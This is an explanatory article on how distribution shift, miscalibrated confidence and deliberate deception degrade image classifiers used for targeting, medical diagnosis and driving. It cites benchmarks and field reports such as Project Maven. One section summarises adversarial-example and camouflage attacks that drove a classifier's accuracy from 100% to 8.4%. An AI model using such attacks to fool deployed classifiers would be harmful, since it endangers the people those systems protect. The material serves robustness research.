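# Distribution shift and deception in perception systems that make high-stakes decisions

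## What does a perception system decide, and how can the world differ from its training?

A perception system is software that converts sensor data, such as a photograph, a thermal image or a radar return, into a label for what is there, for example "pedestrian", "tumour" or "civilian truck". Cars use these systems to brake, and hospitals use them to read scans. Armed forces use them to find and classify possible targets, a task they call automatic target recognition. Modern systems are usually built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers tune these values until the network's outputs match a collection of labelled examples.

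The robotics researcher Cummings (2026) reports that the vast majority of AI in weapons consists of hand-written rules, though militaries are making significant efforts to add neural networks. Some weapons may already have them. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and reportedly has AI-based targeting. Russia has used it widely in Ukraine. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it, so a label can lead directly to a strike.

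### From the sensor to the act

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) splits the work of an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. The military counterpart is the "kill chain", which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. Suppose a drone flies over a country road with a truck on it. The drone's camera records the scene as a grid of numbers, and the later stages have only this grid to work with.

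An object detector then processes the grid. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) explains that a detector outputs boxes around objects, with scores for a list of classes that its developers fixed in advance. A typical detector proposes around a thousand boxes per image. A confidence threshold removes the low-scoring ones, and many designs then delete duplicates. Developers usually set the threshold where it gives the best average precision on familiar test images. No later stage receives the boxes that score below it.

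For the box around the truck, the network computes one raw number per class. Write $f_k(x)$ for the raw number of class $k$ on image $x$, with $K$ classes in all. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into scores:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Suppose the raw numbers are 4 for "military truck", 3 for "civilian truck" and 1 for "tank". The softmax scores are then 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. If the decision stage passes on any military truck that scores above 0.7, it passes this one on, and the system may alert an operator, follow the vehicle or release a weapon. With a threshold of 0.8, the system takes no action.

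The three scores must add up to 1, whatever the camera recorded. If all three classes fit the image far worse, so that each raw number was 10 lower, the scores would not change, because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs. The classifier has to label a photograph of a cactus as one of the two animals. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog together, it may score each at 0.5, which looks like doubt even if the evidence for both is strong.

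Many detectors partly address this problem with a "background" class for things that are not of interest. But *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) points out that developers can only train a network to reject the kinds of clutter they have examples of. When a detector meets another kind of object, it may still give it a known label, or it may ignore it. In an example from *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024), a detector with no class for zebras reports a horse. When Montoya and colleagues ran a road-scene detector on an existing benchmark of everyday photographs, it detected nothing in 59% of the images in one set. The drone over the road could similarly miss an ambulance parked beside the truck.

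### Why a high score is not a probability of being right

Softmax scores can be treated as probabilities, as engineers often do, only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct, and so on for other scores. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee this. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that scores had come to match accuracy less closely, even as networks made fewer errors. It also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides every raw number by a constant $T$ before applying softmax. Developers choose $T$ using familiar images. With $T=2$, the truck's score drops from 0.705 to about 0.55, but "military truck" still ranks first.

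Temperature scaling works well on data similar to the training data. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence score and accuracy, in several generations of image classifiers. Older models tended to give scores that were too high, while the newest gave scores that were too low. Temperature scaling cut the error of ConvNeXt, one of the newest models, from 0.094 to 0.016.

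In the same experiments, blur, noise and similar corruptions generally raised scores relative to accuracy, which made the older models more overconfident and partly offset the underconfidence of the newer ones. At the two highest of five levels of corruption, every recalibration method left a recent model called EVA worse calibrated than no recalibration at all. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure for networks that classify satellite images. Under cloud, one model had a calibration error of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, because the scaling constant was fitted to clear images and carries no information about cloud. A different final layer, based on a statistical method called a Gaussian process, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

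There is also a mathematical reason to distrust high scores. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that, under a very mild condition on the network, multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger factor pushes the top score toward 1, and that temperature scaling does not prevent this. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw number is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the factor grows, the input eventually stays inside a single region, where the gap between the top raw number and the others keeps growing, and softmax converts this gap into a score ever closer to 1.

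Real images have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. The experiments still found high confidence on unfamiliar images, though the results were less extreme. A network for ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average top score of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, for which it had no correct label. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding a suitable extra class prevents the behaviour the theorem describes. The guarantee covers inputs very far from the training data, and an image of a house number or a harvester may not be far enough away.

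### How conditions in use differ from training

Let $P(x,y)$ be the joint distribution of images $x$ and correct labels $y$, that is, how often each combination occurs. Distribution shift means that this distribution is different in use:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y)\neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$$

The joint distribution factors as $P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$ or as $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, and the common types of shift are changes in one of these factors.

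In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The objects are familiar but look different. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. The correct label for a truck is the same in both cases, but the network only approximates the relation between images and labels, and it does so best where it had many examples. Failing sensors and unexpectedly thick fog have the same effect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that even a weapon trained on many landscapes may underperform in the tropics if it was tuned and validated only in temperate Europe.

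In label shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same, so each class looks as it did before but is more or less common. This change alone can make most of a classifier's detections wrong. For example, a classifier might flag 90% of military trucks and mistakenly flag 10% of civilian ones. If half of all trucks are military, 90% of the flagged trucks are military. If only one truck in a hundred is military, the figure falls to about 8%, even though the classifier recognises each type as well as before. Similarly, if a hospital took a tumour classifier from a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, and used it to screen the general public, a larger share of the patients it flagged would not have tumours.

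Semantic shift occurs when objects appear that belong to none of the model's classes. If $C$ is the list of classes, then $P_{\text{train}}(y\notin C)=0$ but $P_{\text{use}}(y\notin C)>0$. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the example of a bicycle that appears in front of a system with no bicycle class. The drone's three-class detector would have the same problem if the drone flew over a combine harvester. Better accuracy on tanks and trucks would not help, because every label the detector could assign to the harvester would be wrong.

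Papers define these terms differently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "semantic (label) shift" for the arrival of new classes, and Hodge and colleagues count label shift as a kind of semantic shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reserves "label shift" for changes in class proportions and adds concept shift, in which $P(y\mid x)$ changes. For example, a type of pickup truck that only farmers drove last year may carry fighters this year, so the same picture needs a different label.

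Real deployments rarely involve only one type of shift. A unit that moves from a test range to a foreign town encounters new backgrounds, new class proportions and new vehicles at once. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that researchers favour pure covariate or label shift partly because the calculations are manageable, and that critics find these assumptions insufficient for common tasks. It adds that predicting the new labels meaningfully is not feasible without some assumption about the shift. Any guarantee of performance under shift therefore depends on an assumption about how the world will change.

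### Shifts by chance and shifts by choice

Distribution shift is often unintentional, as when snow falls, a lens gets dirty, or a commander sends a system to a new region. In war, an opponent also benefits from the resulting errors. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2021) stresses that autonomous systems need data that match what their developers used in design and testing, and that conflict is adversarial by nature. The institute's report on the subject, *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), concludes that these systems will inevitably fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate.

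An opponent can cause a shift in two ways. The first is to compute an adversarial example, which is an input altered by using optimisation to find the small change that most damages the classifier's output. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) discusses such inputs as a means of disrupting autonomous weapons. The second is physical disguise or fakery, such as camouflage paint, an inflatable decoy tank, or a false signal that a sensor accepts as real (spoofing). Disguise requires no access to the model, and armies practised it long before machine vision existed.

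Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, attacked a large ConvNeXt classifier that had 100% accuracy on images from ten classes. A quick attack, which computes the change to an image in a single step, reduced accuracy to 89.4%. A stronger attack, which repeats the step many times under the same limit on the size of the change, reduced it to 8.4%. Someone who had run only the quick attack would have thought the classifier fairly robust. Both attacks used the model's internal values, which an attacker may not have, but attackers can also compute a change on one network and use it on another. When Gupta and Passerone did this against a second model, ImageBind, accuracy fell from 100% to 74.8%.

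This is why average accuracy under natural conditions is a poor predictor of accuracy against an opponent. Let $S$ be the set of conditions that could arise and $\text{err}(s)$ the error rate in condition $s$. A field trial estimates the average of $\text{err}(s)$, weighted by how often each condition occurs. An opponent who knows the system's weak points can push the error rate towards $\max_{s\in S}\text{err}(s)$. Suppose a classifier is always right against nineteen paint schemes and always wrong against a twentieth. If all twenty are equally common, its accuracy is 95%, but it falls to zero if the opponent paints all its vehicles in the twentieth. Money, time and knowledge limit how much of $S$ an opponent can reach.

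### Irreversible decisions and unequal errors

A wrong label can always be corrected, but a decision becomes irreversible if a person or machine acts on the label before anyone has had the chance to catch the mistake, and nobody can undo the effects. Hein and colleagues suggest that when an input is unfamiliar, a car should use its other sensors, or a hospital should ask a doctor to check the diagnosis. Both remedies need time between the label and the act. A hospital usually has days before surgery, while a car at speed may have less than a second. With a weapon, the mistake must be caught while someone can still call off the strike. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* considers having a person monitor the weapon until impact, with the ability to abort the mission, but warns that people are likely to make errors in such tasks.

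A target classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a strike on something other than a target, and a false negative is a real threat that the system misses. For an offensive weapon that searches for vehicles, a false positive may kill civilians, while a false negative often means only that a tank survives until the next search. A defensive weapon that protects a ship may have no time for a second look, and a single missed missile may sink the ship.

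These costs determine how sure a system ought to be before it fires. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is a real target, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a wrongful strike and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Firing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and holding fire has one of $p\,C_{FN}$, so firing is the cheaper choice only when

$$p>\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a miss, $p$ must exceed 0.99, but if a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful shot, $p$ need only exceed 0.1. These ratios are illustrative, and setting real ones is a moral and political judgement. A threshold that developers chose for its average precision does not reflect that judgement. The rule also requires $p$ to be a true probability, so a softmax score that is wrong by 0.4 under cloud cannot be used in its place.

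Defensive systems with a low threshold for firing can still do harm through false positives. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an American aircraft hit a US F-16 in December 2026, after drone and missile threats in and near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15E jets in March of that year, and in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter. The report does not attribute any of these cases to AI, but they show that forces under threat of attack can fire on their own side. A faster classifier with the same low threshold could make the same mistake. On a tense border, a false positive could cause wider damage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical patrol system that interprets warning shots as an attack and returns fire.

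## How much accuracy do image classifiers lose under new conditions?

Researchers measure the effect of distribution shift by testing a classifier on held-out images from its training distribution and then on images that differ in some known way. Sometimes the second score is almost as high as the first, but in other cases it is no better than random guessing, and researchers could not have predicted this from the first score.

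### Four benchmarks

Many of these tests build on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, copied its test images and damaged the copies with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, each at five strengths. The result, ImageNet-C, let researchers compare classifiers on identical damage. One of its measures divides a classifier's loss of accuracy by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

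$$\text{relative corruption error}=\frac{\sum_{s}\left(E_s-E_0\right)}{\sum_{s}\left(E_s^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_0^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Here $E_0$ is the error rate on clean images and $E_s$ is the error rate at strength $s$. A value of 1 means that the classifier loses as much accuracy as AlexNet does. ResNets, which came several years after AlexNet, made far fewer errors on clean photographs, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that they were hardly more resistant to corruption by this measure.

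ImageNet-C may overstate how much accuracy classifiers lose in some uses. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a later objection that the benchmark treats every corrupted image as the model's first encounter with that corruption. The classifier in a car that has driven through rain for an hour could have adapted to it.

In 2019, Recht and colleagues released ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs they collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, without deliberately degrading the images. Classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet the same year. It shows household objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and in rooms where they don't normally belong, and accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points.

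*WILDS* (2020) examined shifts that occur in real applications. One of its datasets contains wildlife photographs from camera traps, which are automatic cameras. Models learn to identify 182 species from more than 200 cameras and are then tested on photographs from new cameras, where the lighting, angles and vegetation differ. The score, macro F1, reflects both missed animals and false detections and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. It fell from 47.0 at familiar cameras to 31.0 at new ones.

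Another WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, consists of small image patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently. The task is to detect whether a patch contains tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital absent from the training data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested many models on this task. Those with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Half of the test patches contain tumour, so 50% is no better than guessing. Accuracy at familiar hospitals therefore could not show which of these models would work at the new one.

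### Why classifiers learn shortcuts

Training adjusts a network until it makes few errors on the training images. Any feature that helps predict the label reduces those errors, whether it belongs to the object or only tends to appear beside it. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) gives the examples of snow behind wolves and rulers beside malignant skin lesions. In an example from MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a system that has seen few cows at the beach mistakes a cow there for an orca because of the background. Researchers call the link between a label and such an incidental feature a spurious correlation, and they say that a classifier that relies on one has learned a shortcut.

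A simple model from Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, shows why training favours shortcuts. Suppose that in the training images 95% of military trucks stand in forest and 95% of civilian trucks are on roads. The classifier can use the truck's shape and the background. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how clearly shape and background each separate into two groups, and let $\tau$ be the relative weight the classifier gives to the background. If both features vary according to a bell curve, the classifier's accuracy is

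$$\text{Acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The plus sign applies to trucks in their usual surroundings and the minus sign to the others.

If $m_1=1$ and $m_2=4$, the background is much easier to read than the shape. A classifier that ignores the background ($\tau=0$) is right 84% of the time in either setting. With $\tau=0.5$, accuracy rises to 98% for trucks in their usual surroundings and drops to 24% for the rest. Overall accuracy on the training images is 95%, so training selects this classifier over the one that uses only shape. A held-out test set from the same forests and roads would also give 95%. But if the system flew over a region where civilians park their trucks among trees, it would label about three quarters of those trucks as military.

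Domain generalisation methods are designed to prevent this, but they have a poor record. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted spurious correlations in medical data and reversed them in the test data. When the correlation was extreme, ordinary training produced models that did worse than chance. Domain generalisation methods did better in those cases, but still much worse than a model trained without the false cue. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which no such method consistently beat ordinary training on the main benchmarks. Wang and colleagues add that training on adversarial examples, a common defence against deliberate manipulation, can increase a model's reliance on spurious features, although it reduces that reliance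 under some conditions.

### A pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, traced one shortcut in detail. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a hospital network in Indiana. They scored the neural networks by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

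A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. When the two systems were tested separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined score could exceed both because more than 90% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, so a classifier could do well by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

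The researchers then trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have been enough to hide the hospital, because on average the network could identify it with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image. Another network separated images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department without error. The two locations used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they checked the images by hand.

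To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, but the split of cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
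| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict the diagnosis, and the classifier scored about as well in Indiana as at the familiar hospitals. With unequal rates, it scored higher at the familiar hospitals and lower in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, and networks trained on a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital. Still, the gap between the two columns in the most unequal sets is far too large to be due to chance.

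Other medical datasets have had cruder flaws. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most of the published COVID-19 classifiers it reviewed used comparison images from a collection of chest X-rays of children aged one to five. Such a classifier could score well by distinguishing adults from children. A military dataset would have the same flaw if its images of enemy vehicles came from one sensor and its images of civilian vehicles from another.

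### What accuracy on familiar images predicts

Despite these failures, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images often rises together. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on new ones. After they rescaled both axes with the inverse of $\Phi$, most of the plots showed nearly straight lines:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{familiar}})+b$$

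"Accuracy on the Line" showed that image classifiers' accuracy under new conditions closely tracked their accuracy on the original test data. A line fitted to the two accuracies explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer or on more images of the same kind moved a model along the line but not above it.

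The line usually lies below the line of equal accuracy, so even very good models tend to be less accurate on new images than on familiar ones. With $a=0.7$ and $b=0$, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar images would have about 87.5% on new ones. Raising accuracy on familiar images to 99% would raise accuracy on new ones to about 95%, but the error rate on new images would still be about five times the rate on familiar ones.

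Miller and colleagues proved that such a line appears in a simplified setting where the shift has a random direction that doesn't depend on the model. If an opponent who knows the models chooses the direction, the relation can fail, so the line is weak evidence about resistance to deliberate deception.

The linear trend also fails for some natural shifts, including the Camelyon17 hospitals. For small photographs with random pixel noise, the line explained only 44% of the variation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the trend can reverse, so that models that are more accurate on familiar images do worse on new ones. This happened with coloured digits and satellite images when the training labels contained errors, a spurious feature was present, and the models had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels.

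To use the line, a tester must run several models on labelled images from the new condition, because $a$ and $b$ can't be estimated from the familiar data alone. Once the tester has the line for fog, they can use it to predict how well another model with the same training data will do in fog, but dust needs its own line.

A related method predicts accuracy without labels by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer on the new images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracy on the new images has a strong linear relationship with their accuracy on the original images, agreement follows almost the same line. When the relationship is weak for accuracy, it is also weak for agreement, so the tester can tell when not to trust the prediction. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), agreement ranked models almost correctly on two shifted datasets, with rank correlations of 0.926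 and 0.979, even though the models' confidence scores had become badly calibrated on both. The method still requires images from the new condition, which an armed force may not have before it arrives.

A strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar images and their accuracy on new ones can also be an effect of averaging. Salaudeen and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the new images for subsets on which the models with higher accuracy on familiar images did worse. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). In a camera-trap dataset, it fell from 0.89 to −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 photographs, which included half-hidden bobcats and infrared images.

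A search for reversals could find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The reversal weakened but did not disappear when the two groups had entirely different architectures. The images that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so the subsets were not simply the hardest cases. The size of the problem varied by dataset, and in one that tests models on sketches, only a small subset showed even a mild reversal.

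A negative correlation undermines the usual way of choosing a model. A hospital that picked the model with the highest accuracy on its familiar X-rays could end up with one of the least accurate for most of its new patients, and the average accuracy would not show the problem. A negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is low, however, and every model stayed above chance on the tumour images.

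### How failure grows as the weather worsens

Most benchmarks treat a condition such as snow as either present or absent. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) varies its strength gradually. It uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, with small trained add-ons that each introduce one change, such as fog or dust. Increasing the strength of the fog add-on thickens the fog but leaves most of the scene unchanged. The benchmark has 192,168 images and covers 14 changes, including six types of weather or airborne particles and eight artistic styles. An automatic filter removed images in which the object was no longer recognisable, and human viewers found that about 1% of the remaining images did not show the intended class.

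In one experiment, a ResNet-50 classifier for ten kinds of object stayed around 95% accurate in snow, rain and fog up to a strength of 1.5. Accuracy began to fall at 2.0, and it fell most in fog, probably because thick fog hides the object while snow and rain only disturb the image. A test in light fog alone would not have revealed this drop.

Dünkel and colleagues also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier misclassifies it. Failures accumulated gradually as the snow got heavier, but for the cartoon style most occurred at a strength of around 1.5, possibly because the classifiers started labelling the images "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. The ranking of models also changed with strength. A standard vision transformer, a common type of network, did better than the models it was compared with when a painting style was faint but worse when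 the style was strong. A buyer who tested only mild conditions could therefore choose the wrong model for severe ones.

The strength scale has no physical unit, so a commander cannot use these results to predict the visibility at which a system will fail. The results may also underestimate the loss of accuracy in real bad weather, because the same ResNet-50 did worse on real photographs of it than on the generated ones. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and size, but those differences would also affect a deployed system.

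### When test images resemble training images

These comparisons depend on the score on familiar images, which is often wrong when the images come from video or from neighbouring places. A drone that films a street produces hundreds of nearly identical frames. If a developer splits these frames at random between the training and validation sets, the validation set won't reliably measure performance on new images, because it will be full of near-copies of training images and a detector can score well by memorising the street.

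Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, measured this leakage and proposed a way to split the data to avoid it. Their method keeps all frames from one video together, then uses a pretrained network to group images that look alike into clusters, even if they come from different videos. It assigns each cluster to one side of the split while keeping class proportions similar on both sides. On VisDrone, a set of 10,209 drone images from 14 cities, this cut the number of near-duplicates across the split by 98.5%.

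The table shows a small object detector's mean average precision on three datasets. This score summarises how well a detector finds and labels objects, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Split | Validation score | Score on separate test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone images | random | 38.0 | 29.1 |
| Drone images | by cluster | 30.6 | 29.2 |
| Wheat fields | random | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Wheat fields | by cluster | 70.0 | 62.5 |
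| Blood cells | random | 92.4 | 85.6 |
| Blood cells | by cluster | 87.2 | 87.5 |

The detector was equally good on the drone images in both cases, but the random split inflated the developer's estimate of its performance by almost nine points. For wheat, a gap of 7.5 points remained after the careful split because the test images came from Asian regions that the training data did not include. Careful splitting removes this inflation, but it cannot show how the detector will perform in a region that nobody has photographed.

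Patil and colleagues also tried a training method that gives extra weight to the clusters where the detector does badly. It raised the test score for wheat from 62.5 to 68.0, but the score for drone images rose only from 29.2 to 30.0.

### Do larger models and broader training solve the problem?

Developers now usually pretrain a network on a large, general collection of images before adapting it to a task. There is good evidence that this helps with ordinary photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and their captions on the internet and can classify photographs without further training. Its developers, Radford and colleagues, compared it with a ResNet that matched its 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and the ResNet 32.6%.

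CNS-Bench found that both model size and pretraining improved robustness. DeiT3, a vision transformer with a modern training recipe, had a relative corruption error of 0.747 in its small version and 0.574 in its large one. A still larger version did no better, at 0.582, and part of the large version's gain came from higher accuracy on ordinary images. The pretraining method made at least as much difference. A transformer trained only on labelled ImageNet photographs scored 0.926. One first pretrained on the same photographs without labels scored 0.636, which was better than a version pretrained on a much larger labelled collection (0.722). These are clear improvements on 2019, when newer networks were hardly more robust than AlexNet, but even the best of the main models compared still lost more than half as much accuracy as AlexNet did.

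The results for vision-language models such as CLIP are hard to interpret because few outsiders know exactly which images these models were trained on. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models on the subsets that had reversed the trend for other classifiers, the reversal disappeared, and the correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against interpreting this as robustness. The models had not been trained specifically on either the "familiar" or the "new" images, so both may have been unfamiliar. Alternatively, both may have been in the training data, since many of these datasets are public. That would be the same leakage that Patil and colleagues found, but at internet scale.

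Pretraining also seems to help more when the pretraining images contain the kind of variation the task requires. Miller and colleagues found that camera-trap models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line relating accuracy under familiar conditions to accuracy under new ones than models trained on camera-trap images alone. For satellite images, pretraining improved accuracy but left the models on the same line as those without it. They conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with animals seen from a new position but are of little use for pictures taken from directly overhead.

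A theoretical result points the same way. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived an upper limit on the extra error that an ordinarily trained model makes in a new environment:

$$\text{extra error}\le L\cdot d(P_{\text{train}},P_{\text{use}})+C_n$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between the training distribution and the distribution in use, and $L$ is a constant that reflects how sharply errors can change as inputs change. Collecting more images of the same kind reduces the part of $C_n$ that comes from limited data but does not change the first term. Li and colleagues give an example in which the error actually grows in proportion to the distance. Broader training data can reduce the distance, but only if the data resemble the conditions in which the system will work.

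There is little public evidence on how much accuracy image classifiers in weapons lose under new conditions. The satellite images in WILDS test whether a model can recognise 62 kinds of building and land use, and VisDrone consists of drone footage of cities. Both are in ordinary colour. None of the benchmarks described here tests whether a classifier can tell a military vehicle from a civilian one in thermal or radar images, which many targeting systems would have to rely on at night or through cloud. ImageBind, which Gupta and Passerone include in their overview of pretrained vision models, accepts thermal images. But its scores on colour photographs do not measure how well it would recognise a truck by the heat of its engine, or how much accuracy it would lose on a hot afternoon when the road is as warm as the truck.

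## What has happened when such systems were used in the field?

Most public numbers on military classifiers come from officers' remarks and journalists' reporting, which give too little detail for anyone to check them. Road accidents are better documented, because US investigators can obtain a car's logs and publish what its software recorded.

### An Air Force missile recogniser

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* on the military news site Defense One. The program did well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson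 said that the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90%.

The 90% describes the program's own confidence, not its accuracy in good conditions, which Simpson did not give. His wording could mean that the average score was 0.9 or that the program gave high scores to nine inputs in ten. If the average was 0.9, the scores implied about 10 errors in every 100 labels, but the program made about 75.

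An error of that size could reverse a decision to fire. Under the rule given earlier, a 0.9 chance that an object is a real target justifies a strike if a wrongful strike is less than nine times as bad as a miss. At a chance of 0.25, a strike is justified only if a wrongful strike is less than a third as bad as a miss.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from the test which change lowered the program's accuracy. Simpson also gave no sample size. If the program was right on 5 of 20 inputs, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 9% to 49%, but if it was right on 100 of 400, the range would be about 21% to 29%.

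Simpson said the failure came from using the wrong training data. Cummings, also cited in the article, said such brittleness arises when too many training images come from one vantage point. Carmakers can respond by photographing more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get. Military developers have therefore begun to add artificially generated images.

### Project Maven

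The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other intelligence. Every US combatant command now uses it. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson gives the fullest account of its performance in her 2026 book on the project.

In an interview with Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson described the first trials of Project Maven's software, which took place in Somalia. The software assessed each frame of video separately and might find an object in one frame but not in the next, so its markings flickered on and off. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. After a specialist joined them to help adjust the display, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review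 of Manson's book, early versions also labelled clouds as school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

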